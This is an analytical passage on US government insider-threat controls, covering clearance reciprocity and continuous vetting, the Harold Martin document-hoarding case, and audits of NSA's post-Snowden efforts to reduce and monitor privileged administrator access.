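NSA's contract manager treated the e-mail quarrel as a breach of etiquette. She told Snowden that no contractor should ever "call out or point fingers at any government manager". He apologized, and the manager he had offended accepted. This was a reasonable way to handle a single rude e-mail. But Snowden had also gone over his supervisors' heads at the CIA, and someone who knew about the CIA's complaints would have recognized the pattern. The contract manager probably did not know about them.

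Snowden had worked for Booz Allen for less than two months when he left for Hong Kong. His approved leave ended on 31 May. The company began looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first story appeared.

### What reciprocity saves and what it spreads

NSA could approve Snowden in a week because it relied on reciprocity instead of investigating him itself. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) sets out the current reciprocity rules, which date from 2018. An agency must normally accept another agency's investigation and decision, and must decide within five business days whether to do so. It may decline if, for example, relevant new information has emerged or the investigation is more than seven years old. The CIA's refusal in 2010 would fit the exception for new information.

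Reciprocity saves considerable time. A new investigation for a high-risk position took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, counting the slowest cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *USIS Security Clearance Report* (2014) describes a sample of 530 Defense Department investigations from 1999, half of which took 204 days or more, at a time when 600,000 people were waiting for reinvestigation. Without reciprocity, agencies would add to such queues every time a contractor changed customers. Harold Martin, for example, had seven employers.

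Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigation has a 10 percent chance of missing something that should disqualify a person, and that three agencies are considering him. If each agency investigates him separately and their mistakes are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will wrongly clear him, but only a 0.1 percent chance that all three will. If the second and third agencies instead accept the first's decision, a practice called reciprocity, the chance of any mistake falls to 10 percent, but a mistake lets him into all three. This is a good trade-off for most jobs, but a bad one where the point of having three agencies is to prevent any single person from getting into all of them.

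Separate investigations would not be fully independent, because they would use the same questionnaire, many of the same witnesses, and often the same investigators. GAO reported in December 2025 that DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. DCSA's own *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency also makes 85 percent of national security clearance decisions. Abolishing reciprocity would therefore restore little independence unless agencies also used different investigators.

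NSA's approval of Snowden was reasonable given the record it had at the time. The error was that the approval stayed in place after the record changed. An agency that accepts another agency's decision also needs to be told if that agency later doubts it.

The databases do not do this reliably. GAO surveyed 31 agencies, which were not a representative sample. Of these, 28 said the databases at times lacked information they needed for reciprocity, and 26 said the databases at times contained errors, though many of the 26 said errors were rare. Six said that intelligence agencies do not enter polygraph information in Scattered Castles. Some agencies cannot easily consult Scattered Castles because people may open it only in a specially secured room, which not every agency has.

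A phone call would fill some of these gaps, and 30 of the 31 agencies said they sometimes contact each other about a case. But a senior official at ODNI, which sets the rules, told GAO that calling a person's former agency to clarify his record is not part of the reciprocity process. According to GAO, ODNI repeated in September 2024 that reciprocity decisions need no communication between agencies. It also pointed to a rule that agencies must update Scattered Castles at least weekly. GAO replied that the rule was already in force when agencies reported the problems.

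GAO mostly wants agencies to use reciprocity more. It treats their mistrust of each other as an obstacle, and found that it sometimes makes 17 of the 31 agencies hesitate to accept a clearance, although 12 of those said this happened rarely. Some of this mistrust is surely wasteful, since it leads agencies to repeat good work. But an agency that asks for an updated interview before accepting an administrator's clearance is doing roughly what NSA should have done in 2009.

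### Continuous vetting since 2018

In March 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. Under the old system, someone arrested a month after an investigation might not be asked about it for years. Now computers regularly check cleared people against criminal, financial and other records and alert staff to anything relevant, and the staff decide whether to investigate.

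The Performance Accountability Council's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) stated that the whole national security workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting. The council's latest enrollment figure, for April to June 2026, is 78 percent, but this also covers people in public trust positions that involve no classified information. The council expects to enroll everyone by September 2028. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

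The same report rates the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Alerts also contributed to a rise in DCSA's backlog of investigations, from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported in September that contractors had complained about how DCSA handles and resolves alerts, and that the agency was gathering more information about this.

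Continuous vetting would probably not have caught Snowden in 2009. The CIA's concerns were in supervisors' memoranda, not in court or bank records, and an automated check can find those concerns only if the agency enters them in a system that the check searches. The repaired alert in Scattered Castles is a more direct remedy. Continuous vetting may even have a small drawback, which is that investigators might never talk to former supervisors unless an alert prompts them to. A proper reinvestigation of Snowden in 2011 would have included that conversation.

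The reform is also meant to make reciprocity, which it renames "transfer of trust", quicker and better informed. DCSA is combining vetting records into a single repository, and it expected to close the remaining gaps by September 2026. The larger computer system behind the reform, the National Background Investigation Services, has been in development since 2016 and still had no reliable schedule in February 2026, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*. ODNI officials told GAO that the intelligence agencies do not plan to use it, for security and technical reasons. When a contractor moves from an ordinary Pentagon job to an intelligence agency, officials will still have to make sure that any warning about him is passed from one set of records to the other.

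## Harold Martin: seven employers and four agencies over twenty years

Harold Martin worked on classified projects as a contractor for more than twenty years, and for most of that time he took secret papers and files home. There is no public sign that any agency had a warning about him to pass on, whereas in Snowden's case the CIA had a warning that did not reach NSA in time. When the FBI searched Martin's house in Glen Burnie, Maryland, in August 2016, it found material from NSA, the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations on computer networks.

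Martin pleaded guilty before trial, so no jury heard the evidence. The most reliable account is the statement of facts in his plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019), because both sides signed it. Prosecutors gave more detail in earlier filings, but they were arguing a case. The main public sources on his individual jobs are news reports, many of which cite unnamed officials.

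### Martin's jobs

Martin served on active duty in the Navy from 1988 to 1992 with a secret clearance, and then in the Naval Reserve until 2000. The Navy raised his clearance to top secret in August 1994. Between December 1993 and August 2016, at least seven companies employed him and assigned him to parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Each agency required him to hold a clearance, which at times covered sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

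The plea agreement names none of the companies. According to a *New York Times* report, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *NSA suspect is a hoarder. But a leaker?*, Martin had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton since 2009 and moved off its NSA work in 2015. When the FBI arrested him, he was working for the Pentagon's acquisition and technology office in Alexandria, Virginia. CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* puts him at the NSA from 2012 through 2015. Booz Allen also employed Snowden for two months in 2013. After Martin's arrest, the company brought in former FBI director Robert Mueller to lead a review of its security, Fortune (2016) reported.

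The court papers do not support the common assumption that Martin, like Snowden, was a system administrator. The Grand Jury for the District of Maryland wrote only that he worked on "highly classified, specialized projects" and had access to government computer systems, programs and information. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), prosecutors used almost the same words and added that he was studying for a doctorate in information security management, in the same general field as his contract work. In the plea agreement he accepted that he had used a "special skill" to commit and conceal his offense, but the agreement does not identify the skill.

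Martin was probably some kind of computer security specialist. He may have had administrator rights on some of the systems he worked with, but nobody has shown this publicly. If he had no such rights, he could have kept taking documents no matter how few administrators an agency had.

Martin's reported work for Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that broke into foreign computer networks, has attracted more attention than his other posts. Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* reported that he once worked there, as did a 2017 *New York Times* article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. Neither article gives his dates or job title at TAO.

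TAO guarded its work closely even by NSA's standards. It labeled much of this work "exceptionally controlled information", which staff could at first keep only in safes. According to one agency veteran, the safes eventually became so heavy that they threatened the building, and NSA changed the rules to allow locked filing cabinets.

In February 2017, unnamed officials told *The Washington Post* that Martin had taken more than 75 percent of TAO's hacking tools, as Fortune (2017) reported. Neither the indictment, issued the same week, nor the plea agreement includes this allegation. The closest item in either is a user's guide for an intelligence-gathering tool. Prosecutors may have left the tools out to avoid discussing them in court, but the 75 percent figure remains unproved.

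### The twenty documents

The grand jury charged Martin with twenty counts of willfully retaining national defense information, one for each of twenty documents.

| Agency | Documents | Dates | Examples of contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 13 | 1996, 2002, 2007, 2008, 2009 and three from 2014; five undated | Surveillance targets, foreign hacking techniques, the design of a communications system |
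| Cyber Command | 5 | One from 2007, four from May to August 2016 | Gaps in military capabilities, details of operations |
| NRO | 1 | August 2007 | A satellite launch and an unacknowledged ground station |
| CIA | 1 | 2008 | Foreign intelligence sources and methods |

These numbers do not measure how much Martin took from each agency. Prosecutors had thousands of pages to choose from and probably preferred documents they could discuss in court without further harm. But Martin admitted that he had kept all twenty documents, so he certainly had papers from four separate agencies.

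It is less clear where Martin obtained each agency's documents. An agency's name on a document shows who produced it, but Martin may have found it elsewhere. He admitted taking the material from his workplaces, but neither the indictment nor the plea agreement states that he ever worked at the CIA or the NRO. Agencies send each other reports, and Snowden, for example, could read other agencies' pages from his desk at NSA.

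The dates suggest that something similar happened here. The NRO document, the CIA document, the oldest Cyber Command document and two of the NSA documents all date from 2007 or 2008. Martin is unlikely to have had posts at four agencies in two years, so he may have collected several of these documents in a single post. The Pentagon created Cyber Command only in 2009, so the 2007 document must have come from an earlier organization whose work the command took over. But this evidence is weak, because a document's date shows only the earliest he could have taken it.

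The four recent Cyber Command documents are harder to explain. The last is dated 17 August 2016, ten days before the search. Martin had left NSA the year before and was reportedly working for the acquisition office. People who buy equipment for the military might well need to know about gaps in its capabilities, so his new job may have given him proper access to the documents. Or he may have kept an account from an earlier job, which would be privilege creep. The court papers don't show which, but moving him off NSA's contract clearly did not end his access to secrets about military hacking.

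Investigators believed Martin had removed much of his collection before the government tightened its controls in response to Snowden, according to the South China Morning Post's *NSA contractor thought to have stolen classified material the old-fashioned way*. He must have taken the documents from 2014 and 2016 later, while NSA's reforms were already under way.

### A document he had no need to know

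In their detention filing, prosecutors described a top secret SCI document on plans for an operation against "a known enemy of the United States". A warning at the top restricted it to people with an "absolute need to know". The U.S. Department of Justice said Martin was not directly involved in the operation and had no need to know its details. The document is probably the NSA counterterrorism document in count seven, which the grand jury described in very similar words.

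Martin could have found the paper on a shared drive, in an e-mail or on a printer. The warning at the top depended on the reader being honest enough to follow it. His clearance showed that officials had judged him trustworthy in general, but apparently no other check controlled his access to information about this particular operation.

Investigators found a letter among his files that also hints at how much he could see. He apparently wrote it in 2007, addressed it to government employees he worked with, and signed it "Hal". He called them "clowns" who were "missing most of the basics in security practice" and wrote that he had seen "pretty much all your tech secrets" about computer security. He ended by threatening to expose the employees if they harmed his future. Prosecutors cited the letter as evidence of hostility but did not claim that he had sent it. If his boast was accurate, he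 had broad access at that workplace, and he was right that its security was poor.

### How he got the material out

Investigators told *The New York Times* that Martin took paper at first, then CDs, and eventually thumb drives. Officials told the *South China Morning Post* that he had walked out with hidden printouts. In his car, the FBI found a top secret e-mail chain that he had apparently printed from an official account.

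Martin told the FBI in detail how he had taken documents, as Judge Richard Bennett noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), but the public has not seen his account. During the search, he first denied taking anything, then admitted it when agents showed him particular documents. Nine armed agents had put him on the ground and handcuffed him before the interview, and the FBI then questioned him for about four hours without telling him of his right to remain silent. Bennett ruled that Martin had been in custody, so prosecutors could not use his statements at trial.

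As a result, nobody outside the investigation can say how Martin obtained most of these files: with his own accounts, with administrator rights, with a colleague's help, or by picking up paper others had left out. This makes his methods hard to compare with Snowden's.

### The fifty terabytes

Prosecutors estimated in the detention filing that the computers, drives and discs the FBI had seized from Martin held at least fifty terabytes of information in total. They said officials still had to review all of it to find out where it came from and whether it was classified. News reports often misread this as meaning that Martin stole fifty terabytes of classified data. CyberScoop wrote of "up to 50 terabytes of classified government documents", and Nextgov used a similar description.

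The total therefore includes everything on Martin's own machines, such as operating systems, personal files and doctoral research. He also made heavy use of virtual machines, simulated computers that can each take up many gigabytes. A full two-terabyte drive containing just one stolen briefing would have added two terabytes to the estimate.

A footnote in the filing made the misunderstanding worse by equating a gigabyte with about 10,000 pages. Fifty terabytes is 50,000 gigabytes, so the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* put the haul at roughly 500 million pages. Martin would have had to take about 100,000 pages every working day for twenty years to collect that much.

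The classified part may still have been very large. Prosecutors expected to find that much of the material was national defense information, and Martin accepted in his plea agreement that he had kept "a vast quantity" of marked documents. But neither side has published a figure for the classified files. The paper documents filled six bankers' boxes, and some of them were unclassified.

### How NSA found him

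Researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, received messages from a Twitter account named HAL_999999999 shortly before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools online on 13 August 2016. The writer asked for a meeting and added, "shelf life, three weeks". Kaspersky identified the writer as Martin and told NSA, two people familiar with the matter told reporters, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. NSA had not discovered the thefts through its own monitoring. A year later the U.S. government banned Kaspersky's software from its own networks as a spying risk.

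The FBI obtained a warrant for the Twitter account on 25 August and searched Martin's house two days later. Its affidavit said that monitoring of his government computer had shown notifications from the account. This monitoring seems to have helped only after an outsider gave investigators a name to look for. Officials admitted that he had gone undetected since the late 1990s.

Investigators at first suspected that Martin had supplied the Shadow Brokers. His collection included much of what the group had published, according to a 2017 Honolulu Star-Advertiser report, but officials did not believe he had deliberately given it to them. Investigators looked into whether someone had hacked or robbed him, since his home computers had little protection. The group kept publishing while he was in jail. Prosecutors never linked him to the group, and Robert Hur, the U.S. Attorney in Maryland, said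 there was no evidence that he had ever sent classified information to anyone, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

The Twitter messages remain unexplained. emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) notes that somebody could easily have taken over Martin's account to send them, but that his lawyer later seemed to confirm Martin had sent them. The lawyer said there was no indication that Martin had meant to sell anything. Prosecutors declined to comment.

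### Hoarding or stealing

Martin pleaded guilty in March 2019 to the first count, which concerned a March 2014 NSA leadership briefing. In July, Bennett sentenced him to the nine years both sides had agreed on, one year below the maximum for a single count. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019) gave him credit for almost three years served, dismissed the other nineteen counts, and recommended mental health treatment. His conviction therefore covers one document from one agency, although he admitted to the rest.

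Martin's lawyers argued in a sentencing memorandum that he had begun taking work home because he thought it would help him do his job better, and that over time this became a hoarding disorder. Soon after his arrest, his former wife had called him "a bit of a hoarder" who was always working. His lawyers also stressed that the government had found no evidence he was a traitor.

The prosecutor, Zachary Myers, answered that "this is stealing". He told the court that Martin had stored the files in a logical and repetitive way, and Bennett agreed that Martin seemed well organized for a hoarder. Prosecutors had earlier pointed to a loaded gun in Martin's car and to the notes on the back of the printed e-mails. In those notes Martin described NSA's secret computer systems and explained basic ideas, as if for a reader outside the intelligence agencies.

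The notes are the best evidence that Martin intended to share something, but prosecutors never charged him with doing so. Ellingsen (2017) observed in *Harold Thomas Martin III's Indictment and Arraignment* that neither the original complaint nor the indictment suggested any motive. The argument about tidiness is weaker, because people who collect compulsively may still keep their computer files in order, and emptywheel found the claim hard to reconcile with descriptions of his chaotic house. With no sign of a buyer or recipient after three years of investigation, the defense's account is probably closer to the truth.

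If Martin took papers out of habit, he was in some ways harder to catch than a spy. Security officers look for foreign contacts, unexplained money or a grievance, and a man like that may show only a grievance. According to emptywheel, his wife told CBS that he had recognized his illness before his arrest but was afraid he would lose his clearance and his job if he sought treatment. If so, the clearance system discouraged him from disclosing the illness, which might have alerted security officers.

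The thefts were harmful even without a leak. The U.S. Department of Justice's statement on the sentence, *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, explains that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised, and to change or abandon programs as a result. An agency has to plan as though someone copied a file from an unlocked car unless it can rule that out.

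### Bridging over time

Snowden accessed material from several agencies at the same time. Martin may sometimes have done so too, but he built most of his collection by moving between jobs and keeping what he took.

Suppose an engineer works at agency A for five years and then moves to agency B. A closes her account the day she leaves, and B opens one for her the next morning. An auditor comparing the agencies' account lists would never find her on both at the same time. But if she has kept copies of A's files at home, her home will contain secrets from both agencies once she takes home a file from B, even though both agencies managed her access correctly.

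Each agency could see only its own part of Martin's career. NSA could in principle have checked what he printed at NSA, but it could not know what he had carried out of a different building ten years earlier. When he changed jobs, the new agency needed to know whether his clearance was in good standing, and as far as anyone has reported, it always was. Background investigators would have seen his full list of employers, but seven in twenty-three years is not unusual for a contractor, and investigators do not search people's houses.

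He could also work slowly. A full bankers' box holds roughly 2,500 sheets, so his six boxes held perhaps 15,000, or about three for each working day over twenty years. No agency would notice three extra sheets a day from someone who read documents for his job. He may have copied digital files in much larger batches, but a thumb drive is as easy to hide as a few folded pages.

Since no agency could see what Martin had accumulated, each had to stop him from taking material out of its own facilities, for example by searching bags or restricting printing and removable media. These controls protect only the agency that uses them. Even if NSA had stopped him completely in 2012, he would still have had whatever he had taken home from earlier workplaces, and he could have resumed taking material at the next one.

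Many stolen secrets lose their value as they go out of date. The oldest document in the indictment, a weekly NSA status summary from August 1996, was probably worth little by 2016. The design of a communications system may stay accurate for much longer, and revealing a human source's identity can endanger the source for life. An agency cannot change an informant's name, though it can change its passwords and encryption keys whenever someone leaves, as a developer could replace the shares of a split model.

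## NSA's attempt to reduce administrator access after 2013

Harold Martin kept taking NSA documents after the agency began Secure-the-Net, a program meant to prevent such losses. NSA started the program in June 2013, the month newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents, and it grew to forty initiatives to tighten controls on computers and data and to monitor staff more closely. Several directly concerned system administrators. NSA wanted fewer people to have privileged access, and it wanted to know what those people were doing.

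*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), by the Department of Defense Inspector General, is the main public source on the results of NSA's effort. Congress had required the audit to find out whether NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden used. The government released a heavily redacted version in June 2017.

### What the auditors checked

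NSA's director wanted all forty initiatives finished by June 2015. That month, NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed thirty-four. Officials later told the auditors that the director had extended the deadline for eight initiatives, but the documents they provided did not support this. The House Intelligence Committee reported that, according to NSA's list, four were still outstanding in August 2016.

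The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They examined the seven initiatives they thought mattered most for controlling people with privileged access, so their results can't be projected onto the other thirty-three. They visited NSA's headquarters, its center in Texas, its Utah data center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University, where NSA is a tenant, but not Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. They did not choose the sites by statistical sampling, so what they saw in the server rooms applies only to those sites. Their findings on the number of privileged users are stronger because they came from agency-wide records.

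| Initiative | Purpose | When NSA reported it complete | Auditors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New administration model | Sort administrators into tiers with different rights | December 2014 | Effective |
| Assess the number of administrators | Find out who has administrator rights and remove those not needed | August 2013 | Effective |
| Two-person access | Keep anyone from being alone in a data center or machine room | Still in progress | Partial |
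| Two-stage authentication | Make administrators prove their identity in two ways | Still in progress | Partial |
| Oversight of privileged users | Monitor their activity with software | Not public | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Reduce the number of people with privileged access | July 2013 | Not effective |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Reduce the number of people who may use removable media | March 2014 | Not effective |

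Some press reports described NSA's progress more favorably than the auditors had. For example, Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* credited the agency with implementing four of the seven, though NSA had only partly implemented two of those.

### Administrator tiers

Under a tiered model, a technician who repairs desktop computers does not need the rights to reconfigure a server that thousands of people use. NSA's model had three tiers. Officials redacted most of each tier's description, but tier 3 is presumably the most powerful, because Congress later singled it out for the tightest control.

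The auditors rated this initiative effective after checking that the model contained tiers, defined different kinds of privileged user and had an accompanying policy. The policy is dated 20 January 2016, more than a year after NSA reported the initiative complete and in the same month that the audit began. The rating means that NSA had designed a sensible system and written it down, but NSA could still have put too many people in the top tier.

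### Rooms, racks and logins

NSA applied two-person access, which requires two authorized people to be present, to the data centers and machine rooms that hold its servers. The auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter. But inside the rooms at the Texas, Utah and North Carolina sites, the auditors saw unlocked server cabinets, and NSA had no guidance on managing the keys.

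If the server racks are unlocked, someone who comes in to replace a part in one machine can reach all the others. The second person may be busy, or may not know which machines the first is supposed to touch. The Department of Defense Inspector General also found that NSA was not sufficiently overseeing people and equipment inside the rooms.

Locking server racks and requiring two people to enter server rooms would not have stopped Snowden, because he copied files from a workstation on a desk. Two-person control of removable media, the measure most relevant to his case, might have stopped him. It was also part of Secure-the-Net, but it was not among the seven initiatives the auditors examined, so the public audit does not show how well NSA applied it.

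Two-person controls can also double personnel costs, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers*. This may partly explain why organizations use them more readily for doors than for everyday work.

Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to log in with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a digital certificate. This keeps out a thief who has only the password, but gives less protection against someone who has both, as NSA said Snowden did with one co-worker's login. NSA had begun requiring this of the administrators it considered most dangerous, but had not covered all of them. Officials admitted they had not followed a formal process in deciding which tier 2 administrators to include first.

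The House Intelligence Committee called this one of the program's relatively simple steps and noted that NSA had not finished it by July 2014, over a year after the first disclosures.

NSA did worse on monitoring. It had not fully implemented the technology to oversee privileged users' actions. The auditors recommended automated monitoring for all system and network administrators, but NSA did not commit in its reply to covering everyone. Officials redacted nearly all the details, including how many administrators NSA was monitoring. Monitoring is the only one of the seven controls that applies to an administrator who has the right permissions, is alone at her own desk and has logged in as herself.

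### How NSA lost count

Before Secure-the-Net, NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Shortly after Snowden's disclosures, it gave ODNI a number from a spreadsheet that staff had kept by hand. When the auditors asked for the evidence three years later, NSA no longer had the spreadsheet. Despite repeated requests, it could not give them records showing how many privileged users it had before and after the reduction, or how many people had lost access.

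The auditors had to reconstruct what happened from interviews and old e-mails. NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a group of users. Between July and September 2013, those users had to send e-mails explaining why they needed their access back, and officials considered each request. Several privileged users confirmed that they had gone through this process.

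The auditors called this a zero-based approach, because a person started with no rights and had to justify each one. It is a good way to find access that nobody needs any more. The agency removes all rights and sees which ones people ask to have back, so managers don't have to identify unnecessary rights, which takes effort and may annoy their staff. But NSA applied it to only some of its privileged users, and the rest kept their existing rights.

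NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, when people had only begun to reapply for their old access. They continued to reapply for another two months. The auditors tracked the numbers until May 2016 and found "a continued and consistent increase" after re-enrollment started. In the auditors' view, the 2013 exercise gave NSA its first usable count, which NSA treated as the reduction itself when it should have used it as a baseline for reducing the number.

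Much the same happened with data transfer agents. NSA had also kept its list of them by hand, and the file had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. After Secure-the-Net began, officials estimated how many agents there were but acknowledged that they could not substantiate the number. In January 2014 NSA required everyone who wanted the authority to request it. By March there were fewer requests than estimated agents, so NSA reported that it had reduced their number.

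An agency cannot measure a reduction if it only guessed the starting number. In a hypothetical case, an agency guesses that it has 2,000 data transfer agents, cancels every authorization, receives 1,500 new applications, and reports a reduction of a quarter. If it actually started with 1,200 agents, the number has risen, and if it started with 3,000, the number has fallen by half.

The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that NSA had wanted to overhaul the process so that it could identify and vet all data transfer agents (DTAs), not to reduce their number. That aim was sensible and arguably more urgent, since 1,500 vetted agents are safer than an unknown number of unvetted ones. But the initiative was called "Reduce the Number of Authorized DTAs", and NSA had reported it complete under that name.

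The number of approved agents then rose over the following year, at each of the two dates the auditors checked. These figures may overstate how many people held the authority at each date. The auditors described them as cumulative totals but did not explain whether they had subtracted people who had since given up the authority. They also noted that a person could be counted twice, since there was one kind of authority for staff whose main job is moving data and another for administrators who use removable media in their work, and someone could hold both.

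### What the numbers show about privilege creep

The audit is the best official evidence on privilege creep at an intelligence agency because it covered the whole agency. Other official accounts follow one person's career and often cannot establish whether he kept access from an earlier job. The audit found that the NSA had no reliable record of who held privileged access and had to revoke access before it could learn who wanted it. The number of holders then climbed again. Without a reliable record, an agency cannot consistently remove old access rights when people change jobs.

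But growth in the number of privileged users does not measure privilege creep. An administrator who moves to another system and keeps her access to the first adds nothing to the total, because NSA had already counted her. An agency that builds a new data center may need another fifty administrators, none of whom has more access than the job requires. The auditors did not publish a breakdown that would separate these cases.

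The auditors rated NSA's assessment of its administrators effective because it had taken privileged access away from people whose duties did not require it, but they also found that NSA had not reduced the number of privileged users. Both findings can be true, since NSA removed some people's access in 2013 and then gave access to others or restored it to the same people. FCW's *Watchdog* reported that NSA had "culled" its administrators and, a few paragraphs later, that it had failed to cut privileged users.

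The approval process may be part of the reason. The auditors recommended that NSA require approvers to use consistent procedures, base their decisions on mission needs, and periodically compare the number of privileged users with the number required. This suggests that approvers were not already applying one standard. Approval is usually the easier choice, because an approver can see the work that refusing a colleague's request would delay, while the added risk is small and spread across the agency.

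The most useful missing figure is the number of people who lost privileged access in the summer of 2013 and never asked for it back. They could do without that access, so their number would be a rough minimum for the excess in that group. NSA could not document this number. Officials redacted other figures, including every count of privileged users between 2013 and 2016. Outsiders therefore know that the number of privileged users rose, but not by how much, how many of the new ones were in the top tier, or how many were contractors.

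### The promised 90 percent cut

On 8 August 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", though he said it was not doing so fast enough. The Fiscal Times put the number of administrators at about 1,000, including Snowden, so the plan would have left roughly 100. The Washington Times (2013) reported that NSA would make the cuts over the coming years by moving to a cloud system that would automate much of the work of transferring data and securing networks.

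The audit shows no sign of a cut on that scale. When Alexander spoke, people who had just lost their privileged access were e-mailing to get it back. The total then grew for almost three years, according to the auditors.

Alexander and the auditors may have been counting different people. He was talking about system administrators, while the auditors counted everyone with privileged access, including network administrators and people who ran isolated machines. NSA could have eliminated many administrators' posts while giving privileged access to others, such as engineers building the new cloud system. But if NSA had cut its administrators by anything like 90 percent, its managers would surely have said so when the auditors criticized them for failing to reduce privileged users. The readable parts of their reply mention no such cut. The figure of 1,000 is also doubtful, since NSA could not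 document any of its counts from that summer.

Schneier thought Alexander had the right idea, if too late, because the best defense is to need fewer trusted people. For bridging, the benefit depends on how an agency reduces their number. If NSA automates the work of ten administrators, each responsible for one system, and leaves one person in charge of the automation, that person can reach all ten systems. Having fewer administrators makes it less likely that one of them is disloyal, but each may be able to do more damage.

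### NSA's defense

Gregory Smithberger, NSA's chief information officer, called the progress "a good news story" in his reply to the auditors. He wrote that NSA was very proud of having improved its security while continuing its mission across a vast and complex network. He argued that no single measure could remove the danger from insiders, so NSA relied on many layers of defense, and that together these had reduced the risk significantly.

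The sharpest disagreement was over the auditors' statement that, according to the deputy chief information officer, NSA "was more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". Smithberger asked them to write instead that NSA had taken a tactical and reactionary approach because of the urgency after June 2013. The auditors agreed that this was a fair description but kept their sentence because they thought NSA should also have had a strategy.

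NSA was probably right to remove access in 2013 before reviewing the details, because the number of administrators was unknown and a huge leak was still unfolding. But that urgency does not explain why NSA assessed the risks to its systems only in April 2016, or why staff sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after NSA had declared the initiative complete. It also does not explain why the number of privileged users rose in 2015 and 2016, when the emergency was over.

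Smithberger also argued that NSA's task had grown. After years of policy that favored the "need to share" over the need to know, the intelligence agencies were moving to a common computing environment (IC ITE), and NSA was doing most of the technical work. This changed both how much its technical staff had to do and how they did it.

This is a reasonable explanation for some of the growth in privileged users. It also makes that growth worrying, because an administrator of a shared system can reach the data of every agency that uses it. The House Intelligence Committee expected IC ITE to make the agencies' data more secure overall but to increase risks in other areas, which its report does not publicly identify.

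NSA agreed with all of the auditors' recommendations, but the auditors replied that several of its answers were incomplete, in particular because its plans for two-stage authentication and monitoring left out some administrators.

### What Congress ordered

Congress did not wait for the audit. From the 2014 fiscal year onwards, it gave the agencies a series of orders about insiders, many of them in classified annexes to the yearly intelligence authorization acts. The House Intelligence Committee published a list, which includes these orders on administrators and networks:

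- NSA was to apply a "two person rule" to tier 3 administrators and some in tier 2. The Director of National Intelligence was to report on getting the other agencies to adopt this rule or similar safeguards.
- The Director was to review how agencies managed privileged access, try to reduce the number of tier 3 administrators, and make sure that a tier meant the same thing at every agency.
- The Director was to ensure that measures against insider threats fully covered contractors and their facilities.
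- NSA was to produce a plan for completing its network security improvements by the end of 2018, including on systems outside the buildings it controlled.
- Inspectors general at every agency with national security systems were to report on how those agencies detected people removing data.

Other orders required continuous evaluation of people with security clearances, automatic sharing of adverse information between agencies, and near-immediate updates to the flags in Scattered Castles, where Snowden's had appeared too late.

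The two-person rule for administrators goes further than NSA's data center initiative because it applies to a type of person rather than a type of room, so it could cover an administrator who changes permissions from her desk. Consistent tiers would help when administrators move between agencies. If one agency's tier 2 is another's tier 3, an administrator can gain considerable power by changing jobs without appearing to have been promoted.

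It is unclear how far the agencies complied. The 2016 audit did not test the two-person rule for administrators, and it found that the number of privileged users kept increasing, which gives little reason for optimism about tier 3. In its report on the fiscal 2017 authorization bill, the House committee also directed the intelligence community's inspector general to assess the reforms at six other organizations, including the CIA, which was slower than NSA in some respects. No such assessment seems to be public.

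### Later audits

The Department of Defense Inspector General audited NSA again the following year. *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) dealt more with devices and networks than with people. According to the Inspector General's notice, its official purpose was to determine whether NSA had effective controls to protect its systems from insiders and outsiders. Officials redacted almost all the findings, but the visible parts of the recommendations and of NSA's reply show that the agency still had trouble keeping accurate counts.

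The auditors recommended that NSA identify how many enclaves it had and where they were. An enclave is a group of devices that is either standalone or separated from other networks by a firewall or similar barrier. NSA replied that it had compiled a single authoritative list, starting with what its offices reported, and that its teams were still finding more enclaves.

NSA explained that it did not know about some networks because, until a reorganization in August 2016, its chief information officer had directly managed only office systems and the largest mission systems, while other directorates ran the rest. This division probably also helps explain why nobody had a complete list of privileged users in 2013, since an agency is unlikely to know who administers a network it does not know about.

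The auditors asked NSA's director, Michael Rogers, to check whether the initiatives NSA had reported complete met their goals. Rogers accepted that NSA had lacked a prioritized strategy and sufficient internal controls. His staff described a much more careful system of measurement than the one used in 2013, with a checklist for each network, designated officials to verify every item, and a dashboard that updated automatically where possible. One goal was that no administrator could act unobserved or conceal their actions.

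NSA expected to finish between April and June 2018 and invited the auditors to return afterwards. NSA agreed with the findings, but the auditors were not yet satisfied with its plans and classed eight of their ten recommendations as unresolved.

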